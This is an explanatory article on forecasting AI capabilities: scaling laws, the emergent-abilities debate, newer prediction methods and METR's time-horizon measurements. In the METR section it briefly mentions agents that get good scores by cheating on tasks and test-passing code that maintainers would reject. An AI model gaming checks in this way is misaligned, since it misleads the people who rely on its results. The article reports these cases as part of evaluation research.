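# How predictable are advanced AI capabilities, and how quickly could AI act in the world?

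## What is being predicted, and by whom

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concern what future systems will be able to do, how soon, and how quickly they could change the world outside the computer. Researchers disagree about all of this, and also about how much of the future a very intelligent system could itself foresee.

Predicting an AI's actions is a different problem from predicting their outcome. Suppose a beginner plays chess against a top engine, which is far stronger than any human. The beginner can predict that the engine will win, but not every move it will make. Anyone who could predict every move could play those moves themselves, and would then be as strong as the engine. *Vingean uncertainty* makes this point about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

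Playing chess against an engine doesn't help a beginner predict whether it will rain next week. It doesn't help the engine predict rain either, because a chess position is fully visible and obeys a few fixed rules, unlike the atmosphere. The engine may choose a move in a fraction of a second, but the beginner still takes a minute to reply, so the game lasts about as long as the beginner spends thinking. Losing to a chess engine today is also poor evidence of how strong engines will be in 2030.

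### Four questions

Arguments about AI often slide between four questions:

1. Can people forecast what the next AI systems will be able to do? A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a new model would like to know beforehand whether that model will, say, find security holes in banking software.
2. How fast will those abilities grow? Modest differences in the measured rate matter a lot here. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Doubling every seven months means growth of about 3.3 times in a year. Doubling every four months means eight times.
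3. How fast can a capable system change things? Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compare the game-playing program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved through rounds of practice, but AlphaZero needed a few hours of play against itself and the cars needed over two decades, because safety limited how much driving each round could add.
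4. Can anyone foresee the effects, whether people or the system itself? Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis.

Answering one of these questions rarely settles another. A lab might forecast its next model's test scores accurately and still have no idea what customers will do with the model. AI could improve enormously in a year but change little in hospitals that take ten years to adopt it.

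It also matters who is predicting. People forecast AI from records of earlier models' size, cost and scores. An AI system that forecasts the weather or an election works from measurements of the atmosphere or of voters, and its accuracy is limited by how hard they are to predict. Evidence that AI progress follows a smooth curve therefore doesn't show that AI can predict elections, nor would a proof that nobody can forecast the weather a year ahead show that next year's AI models are hard to predict.

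### How developers build a language model

Most of the systems in these disputes are language models. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It is a neural network, which consists of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Training sets the weights in two main stages, and nobody writes grammar or chemistry into the network by hand.

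The first stage is pretraining. The training software feeds the network text from a very large collection, much of it from the internet, and compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts helped to write, says pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Learning to predict the next token can produce useful abilities, because a network that can multiply is better at predicting a text that ends with the answer to a multiplication. The same goes for chemistry, French and the plots of detective novels.

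Pretraining loss measures how badly the network predicts text that it did not train on. If the network gave the actual next token a probability p, the penalty for that token is −log p, and the loss is the average penalty:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the network assigns the correct token a probability of one half and 4.6 when it assigns one in a hundred, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale, *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of ten means that the network's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a random choice among ten equally likely tokens.

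A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a coding scheme can give the shortest codes to the tokens the predictor rates most probable. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), relies on this equivalence. It describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of using the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

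A freshly pretrained network continues documents but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. It learns to do so largely in the second stage, reinforcement learning. The model produces whole attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score can come from human preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs or a sum comes out right. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers also use it to train models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which uses more computing power at the time of use and has brought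 large gains in mathematics and programming.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how much the second stage adds. They had about equal pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of overall capability and o3 scored 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. So even an accurate forecast of pretraining loss predicts only part of what the finished model can do.

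Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most Claude models of that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. One chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do 10²⁶ operations, while 50,000 such chips at full speed would need a little over three weeks.

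Compute alone is an incomplete guide to what a model can do, because algorithms also improve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, estimates that the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of three each year. Effective compute, which combines the two, grows more than tenfold a year on these figures.

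### Agents, benchmarks and superintelligence

An AI agent is a system that can plan, use tools and act towards a goal with little supervision. In practice, developers build one by connecting a language model to software that lets it run programs, browse the web and keep notes. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats. This affects how quickly AI could act in the world, because an agent can send an email or alter a database itself, while a chatbot can change the world only through the person reading its answers.

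A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that by late 2025 leading models scored over 90% on a widely used set of undergraduate-level exam questions and over 80% on a graduate-level science test. Once every new model scores near the top of a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them, which is one reason researchers keep returning to pretraining loss.

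High scores can also be hard to interpret. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the exam mostly tests recall, which language models excel at, while the work that would change the legal profession most, such as preparing court filings, has no single correct answer to grade against. The objection is strongest against exam-style tests and weaker against tests that require an agent to deliver working software, though they argue that even good coding benchmarks leave out many aspects of real software engineering.

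Superintelligence here means a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers use the word for something much stronger, an intellect with any amount of memory and computing power, limited only by the laws of physics. Any limit on that stronger intellect also applies to every weaker system, but a system could fall well short of it and still be far ahead of every human.

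### What AI can do in December 2026

The strongest released models, among them OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, converse fluently in many languages, write and debug software, find security flaws, and settle mathematical research problems that had been open for decades. Working as agents, they can finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that developers increasingly use AI to build its next version. Anthropic also has unreleased models, including one from November 2026 that scores well above Fable 5.2. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week. Performance remains uneven. In July 2026, the United Nations panel still listed reliability, factual accuracy and work with physical systems among the weak points. Some failures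 are also strange. Willison (2026) quotes a review by the developer Theo Browne, who asked Astra to make a new level for the video game *Outer Wilds*. Astra can manage many subordinate agents on a long task, but two hours into this one it had stopped to ask Browne which of two obscurely named video files one of its own components was writing to.

### Laplace's intellect

The hope that enough intelligence would bring unlimited foresight is much older than computers. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it at a single instant, and could do all the necessary calculations. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the 1902 English translation of his work, says that "nothing would be uncertain" for such an intellect.

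Laplace's evidence came from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as the same object and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how much the gravity of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb it, and put its closest approach to the Sun near the start of April 1759. The closest approach came in mid-March, near enough for Laplace to count the calculation as verified. From this he concluded that a single molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's orbit, and that only human ignorance makes the two look different.

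Even if that is right about certainty, air can still be harder to forecast than a comet. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially and soon ruin the forecast. Laplace's intellect avoids this problem because it has perfect data as well as unlimited powers of calculation. Better AI adds calculating power and may help people design better instruments, but it does not by itself provide the position of every molecule.

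Laplace thought that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the imagined intellect, and that people therefore need a theory of probability. One of the essay's examples has three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white ones. Someone who knows only this should give a probability of one third to drawing a black ball from the third urn. Someone who also knows that the first urn holds white balls should say one half, and someone who has looked into the first two and found only white balls can be certain that it will be black. The urns are the same in each case, so a claim that something is unpredictable is incomplete unless it specifies who is predicting and what they know.

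### The main camps

MacAskill and others who expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which progress accelerates because AI improves AI, think it likely that advanced AI will drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor represent the view that AI is a normal technology. They expect its largest effects to take decades, as electricity's did, and consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Pachocki and Kaplan, who work at AI companies, think that measurements of progress could help labs pace development. Pachocki has proposed that labs hold back at agreed levels of loss and other measures until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

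The novelist Vernor Vinge held that extrapolation breaks down once intelligences greater than our own appear. The article *Vingean uncertainty* argues that people can still know something about such minds, and can often predict the outcome of their actions better than the actions themselves. Others, drawing on chaos theory and the mathematics of computation, argue that some predictions are impossible for any intelligence. Their critics reply that a capable agent often doesn't need long-range predictions, because it can watch what happens and adjust.

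## Predicting a model's abilities from its size and training

Before training a large model, a developer can usually forecast its pretraining loss quite well. It is much harder to forecast whether the model will be able to add three-digit numbers or find the bug in a program, even though the same training produces both the loss and the abilities.

### The scaling law for loss

A scaling law is a formula that gives a model's loss from its size, its training data or its training compute. To get one, researchers train many smaller models and fit a curve to the results. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this with over 400 models, which ranged from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Their formula is still the most widely used:

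L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted pretraining loss.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens of text that the model trains on.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. No reader of a detective novel can guess every next word.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
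- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of training text.
- A, B, α and β are constants that come, like E, from fitting the curve. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the extra loss shrinks as N and D grow.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, give the constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these, the formula gives the following losses:

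| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Extra loss from size | Extra loss from data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.160 | 0.356 | 2.33 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |

Making the model ten times larger divides the extra loss from size by 10^0.3478, or about 2.2, and lowers the total loss from 2.53 to 2.33. Perplexity falls from 12.6 to 10.3. Another tenfold enlargement, to 100 billion parameters, would lower the loss by only another 0.09. By this formula, even an infinitely large model trained on only 20 billion tokens would have a loss of 2.17, slightly worse than the 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens. Training on more text also takes more compute. Training requires roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the model in the bottom row needs a hundred times as much compute as the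 one in the top row.

Hoffmann and colleagues used their formula to calculate how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text, and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion as the budget grows. This contradicted a 2020 scaling law by Jared Kaplan and others, under which a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. To test their conclusion, they trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

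The 2022 constants were somewhat wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, and found that the published curve fitted them badly. The fitting software had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded one exponent too coarsely. The 2022 constants imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which is what Chinchilla used. The original paper also gave a margin of error for one exponent so narrow that justifying it would have taken around 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check and found that the margin should be over forty times wider, though the advice to scale model size and training text together still holds.

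A formula that helps to choose N and D may still not predict the loss of a much larger model well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on larger models than those it was fitted to, and called it "not a great predictive model". The formula's errors grew with the gap in compute between the two groups of models.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

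Forecasts of loss for models trained with far more compute have worked when a developer kept its training methods the same at every size. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the smaller models' results, where C is training compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results. The prediction was for loss on OpenAI's own software code, which was not in the training data, and it was very accurate.

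OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It extrapolated the average of −log(pass rate), which falls roughly as a power of compute, whereas the pass rate itself doesn't follow a simple curve. OpenAI split the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to plot. The others were nearly as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

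The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. Researchers can't measure the rate of improvement on a problem that small models never solve. This is a serious gap, because those are the problems where a larger model might show a new ability. OpenAI also reported a surprise on a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model can recognise that a bet was sensible even though it lost. Earlier models had got worse at this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

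### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had, which they call emergent. On a graph of score against compute, scores stay close to random guessing and then rise steeply. Someone extrapolating from only the flat part of the graph would not have predicted the rise.

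"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives the example of a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until performance jumped at about 2×10²² operations. Google's LaMDA made the same jump at about 10²³, so the threshold for the same ability differs between families of models. On an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, and those trained with 3 to 5×10²³ did much better.

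Experts can misread the flat part of such a curve. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google later used 2.5×10²⁴ operations to train PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, without making the changes GPT-3's developers had suggested, and PaLM scored well above chance.

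In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. If an addition problem is scored as correct only when the whole answer is right, a model that gets most of the digits right earns nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored such problems with partial credit and, according to Quanta Magazine, found that larger models got steadily more of the digits right.

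A smooth improvement can look like a jump. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% therefore raises the success rate on the whole task from 12% to 82%. A researcher who graded only the whole task would see the model go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, even though its accuracy on each step rose by only nine percentage points.

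Real errors aren't independent, as *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) points out about this formula. Steps also differ in difficulty. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement in which a model's success at tasks very closely tracked how well it predicted about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text, and hardly depended on its predictions of the rest. If just two of the 20 steps are difficult and the model never fails the others, the same improvement raises full success only from 81% to 98%. So the steepness depends on how many difficult steps a task contains, which a forecaster often won't know.

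### What the reply leaves unsolved

People mostly care about full success. The sum of 4,217 and 5,386 is 9,603. A model that answers 1,603 gets three of the four digits right, but someone who used that answer to pay an invoice would pay 8,000 too little. A program with one missing bracket may not run. For people worried that an AI system could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, a smooth curve for the average step is useful only if someone can convert it into a forecast for the whole attack.

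A small error in predicting accuracy per step becomes a large error in predicting success on a long task. If a forecaster expects a new model to get each step right 97% of the time and it reaches 99%, the forecast for each step is off by two percentage points. But for a 20-step task, the predicted success rate is 54% and the actual rate is 82%.

Wei and colleagues had already considered the choice of metric. On six of their tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answer, which improved even in small models whose scores were near chance. But they could not use the loss to predict when scores would start to rise. They also found jumps on tasks where the model picks from a few options. A lack of partial credit for long answers cannot explain these jumps.

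Other evidence suggests that some thresholds are real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted task performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. On some tasks, models improved only once their loss fell below a particular level, even when the metric gave partial credit. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval problem that a network can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, the successive stages through which it processes its input. Changing the metric doesn't remove this requirement. The result is a strong counterexample to the claim that every jump is an illusion, but it comes from a single, purpose-built task and doesn't show how common such thresholds are in ordinary use.

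Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about long answers with all-or-nothing grading, but that doesn't mean the abilities people care about are easy to forecast.

### How many tasks scale predictably?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. They checked whether the score on each task followed a straight line when plotted against a suitably transformed loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) did. Among the other 28, some scores got worse as the loss fell, some went up and down, some were too noisy to show a trend, and some stayed flat and then jumped.

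Small choices by the experimenter also changed the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on one of two text collections, C4 or RedPajama, using HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The two groups of models seemed to improve at the same rate when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the models trained on C4 looked much better when the researchers measured loss on computer code. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and the trends clearly disagreed on three. On a test of common-sense questions, for example, scores went up and down in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The two studies had used different numbers of answer options.

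The 39% figure comes from one set of models and one family of curves, so it isn't the share of all abilities that could ever be predicted. One task appeared to have no trend in one study only because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques might overcome these difficulties.

### Attempts to do better

Forecasts become less reliable when they extrapolate to models trained with far more compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less compute to predict how often a model trained with more would solve a set of problems, and found the forecasts useful only when the smaller training runs used at least about a hundredth of the larger one's compute. Forecasts can also be wrong when a formula fitted to one developer's models is applied to another's. Montgomery,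 Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula to 12 variants of Meta's Llama 2 and applied it to five other models on three kinds of task. Thirteen of the fifteen predictions were within seven points of the actual score, but the worst underestimated a small Google model by 26 points on common-sense questions.

A more direct answer to the problem of small models that score zero is to make the test easier by a known amount. This is the idea of van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They gave models hints of adjustable strength. In some experiments the model saw the first part of a worked solution, and in others it saw the whole solution with some words blanked out. A third method let a stronger model, which had the solution, influence the choice of each token. With enough help even weak models solved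 some problems, and their accuracy rose smoothly with the strength of the hint. The researchers then fitted one S-shaped curve to everything at once:

accuracy ≈ S(b₁ log C + b₂H + b₃)

Here C is training compute, H is the strength of the hint, S is a function that rises from a floor to a ceiling, and the b's are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test.

Their best evidence comes from Delphi, a series of models that share one training recipe. Every Delphi model trained with less than 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When fitted only to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the hinted law predicted the 25.9% score of a model with a thousand times more compute to within three points. An ordinary scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when fitted to models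 with up to 10²² operations. Across all the model families and three mathematics and reasoning tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, the ordinary curve was fitted to only two small models and predicted a score near 100%, when the true score was 12%.

The method needs worked solutions, which will be harder to get for problems at the edge of what experts can do. Its accuracy on Delphi also depended on training several copies of most models with different random starting points. With one copy at each original size, the mean error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Only Delphi, of the five families, was designed as a series for this kind of study. The target models already existed, so these were tests on known results, unlike OpenAI's registered predictions for GPT-4.

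Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast test scores instead of choosing a formula in advance. They used the records of 144 training runs, which covered six model sizes, 24 collections of text and 66 tasks. The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run and the probabilities that the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts the remaining scores. The token probabilities contain information that the average loss leaves out, because two models with the same average can differ in which words they predict poorly.

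The network's mean error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped law, even though the standard law had the true future loss as an input. The standard law's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on familiar ones, while the network's error increased much less. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, since ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

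These small errors are less impressive than they look. On the 57-subject exam, the models' scores varied so little that always guessing the average score from the training data would have been off by only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the neural predictor. The predictor also needs the first fifth of a training run, so a company can't use it to predict a model's abilities before paying for any training.

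### Equal perplexity, equal abilities

Researchers may be able to learn something about a model's abilities without forecasting each one. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues examined over 6,000 snapshots of models at different points in training. They varied one factor at a time and looked at how loss on ordinary text related to loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the training text changed this relationship a lot. Changing the model's size or the settings of the training software made almost no difference, and replacing a transformer, the usual design for language models, with a very different design called Mamba made little difference. They concluded that two models with the same training data and similar training loss will perform very similarly on tests.

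In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use the term "perplexity-capability correspondence" for the claim that models of equal perplexity have equal abilities, even when those abilities were hard to predict. Du and colleagues had found a similar pattern in task performance among models with the same data and architecture but different sizes and amounts of training text.

This helps developers choose between designs. If a new architecture reaches a given loss with half the compute, its developer can expect it to have roughly the abilities that the old one had at that loss, without testing each ability. The link between loss and abilities also gives some reason to be interested in the loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026.

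When a model reaches a lower loss than any before it, forecasters have no earlier model to compare it with. The model could still gain a threshold ability, and the correspondence between loss and ability would only imply that other models with the same training data and loss should have it too.

The evidence also supports a narrower claim than the slogan. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on test answers, and their curve fitted one Mamba model well on a science test even though the model never beat random guessing. Finding that two models have equal loss on the answers does not show that they do the task equally well. The correspondence also holds only if the training data stay fixed, but developers work hard to improve their data.

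A model's loss is hard to predict from very small models. Lourie and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They found no visible law when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one, because small models are unusually sensitive to settings such as how far each training step moves the weights. Even then, small errors compounded when they extrapolated.

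### What reinforcement learning does to the forecasts

Scaling laws for pretraining cover only the first stage of training. In 2023 this hardly mattered for exam scores, since OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The gap in ability between GPT-4o and o3, which had similar pretraining loss, shows that later reinforcement learning had a much larger effect.

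Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found that loss on generic web text is a weak predictor of how well reasoning models perform. They ranked 18 such models, from six families and covering six recipes for later training, on six hard tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. The rank correlation between loss and test performance was only 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

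Patel and colleagues instead fed each model an expert's solution and recorded how well it predicted every token, for instance whether the expert's token was among its top guesses. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise the right next step when given the solution so far. They built 80 such measures, fitted a combination of them on four tests, and used it to rank the models on the other two. The average rank correlation was 0.81. The best single measure, which they chose after seeing the results, reached only 0.62. In a separate experiment on models still in training, their measures roughly halved the error of forecasts that extrapolated to 18 times as much compute. The 0.81 result, however, covers only the ranking of existing models and doesn't provide a score for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

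*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead examined what the best finished models achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. It used results from about 7,000 models that appeared between 2022 and 2026. For each of six tests, it fitted a curve, called a capability boundary, that 98% of the models should fall below. For models pretrained with 10²⁴ operations, the boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

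Zhang and colleagues then fitted the boundaries to models from one period and checked them against models from the next, usually three months later. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the expected share. The boundaries also rose more consistently with compute than the scores of freshly pretrained models did, so compute still helps predict scores after later training. But these forecasts were easy, because they were checked only within the range of compute covered by the earlier models.

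In mathematics, the boundary kept rising. Freshly pretrained models were already close to the boundary on a test of broad knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following, where later training adds the most. The curves also count only pretraining compute. If a developer uses ten times more compute for reinforcement learning, a model's mathematics score can rise with no change in its pretraining compute. Forecasts of mathematical ability from pretraining compute therefore go out of date as later training methods improve.

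## Extending trends in AI capability over time

Forecasters can also ignore training compute and plot what the best models can do against their release dates. This trend reflects every source of progress, including improvements in reinforcement learning that forecasts based on pretraining miss. But it doesn't explain the progress, so forecasters can't use it to tell when one of the sources is about to run out. They also need a measure of capability that still works once new models have mastered the old tests.

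### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether the result is correct.
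2. Skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, do most of the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded.
3. METR connects a model to software tools and runs it on every task six times. Reviewers look for attempts that got a good score by cheating.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.

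The curve can take this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

- P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t.
- h is the 50% time horizon, since P is one half when t equals h.
- k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

If k is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours, and it completes a fifth of the tasks that take a person 32 hours.

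An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. METR's testers have never worked on the project before, so an eight-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in a day. A model that can do such tasks can't necessarily do any eight hours of someone's job. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

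A model with a 50% success rate can also succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose estimated horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would have helped with only some of its failures.

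### How fast the horizon doubles

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update from January 2026, found the same rate over the whole period but faster growth in recent years. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. The last column of this table shows what the best horizon would be a year later if each trend continued:

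| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

Depending on the starting year, a one-year forecast ranges from about half a working week to more than two weeks. The choice of tasks matters too. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models had not changed.

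*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the judgment tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving at this kind of work as well. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing tests and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

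Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and benchmarks are easiest to build from the same kind of task. Benchmark scores may therefore rise faster than ability at work that no program can grade. METR (2026) found a similar contrast inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an adversary. Even in programming, passing an automatic check doesn't guarantee good work. METR's *Notes* report that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the test-passing code changes written by recent agents.

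### How far to trust the measurement

METR is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. Of the 31 tasks in the January collection that take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model can complete nearly every task, a few successes or failures on the longest ones can change the estimate a lot. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66.

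The growth rate of time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis but included the uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon and leaves the growth rate unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

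Difficulty may also not rise evenly along METR's scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025. This may explain some of the apparent speed-up in those years, but it can't explain the later growth from one hour to 12.

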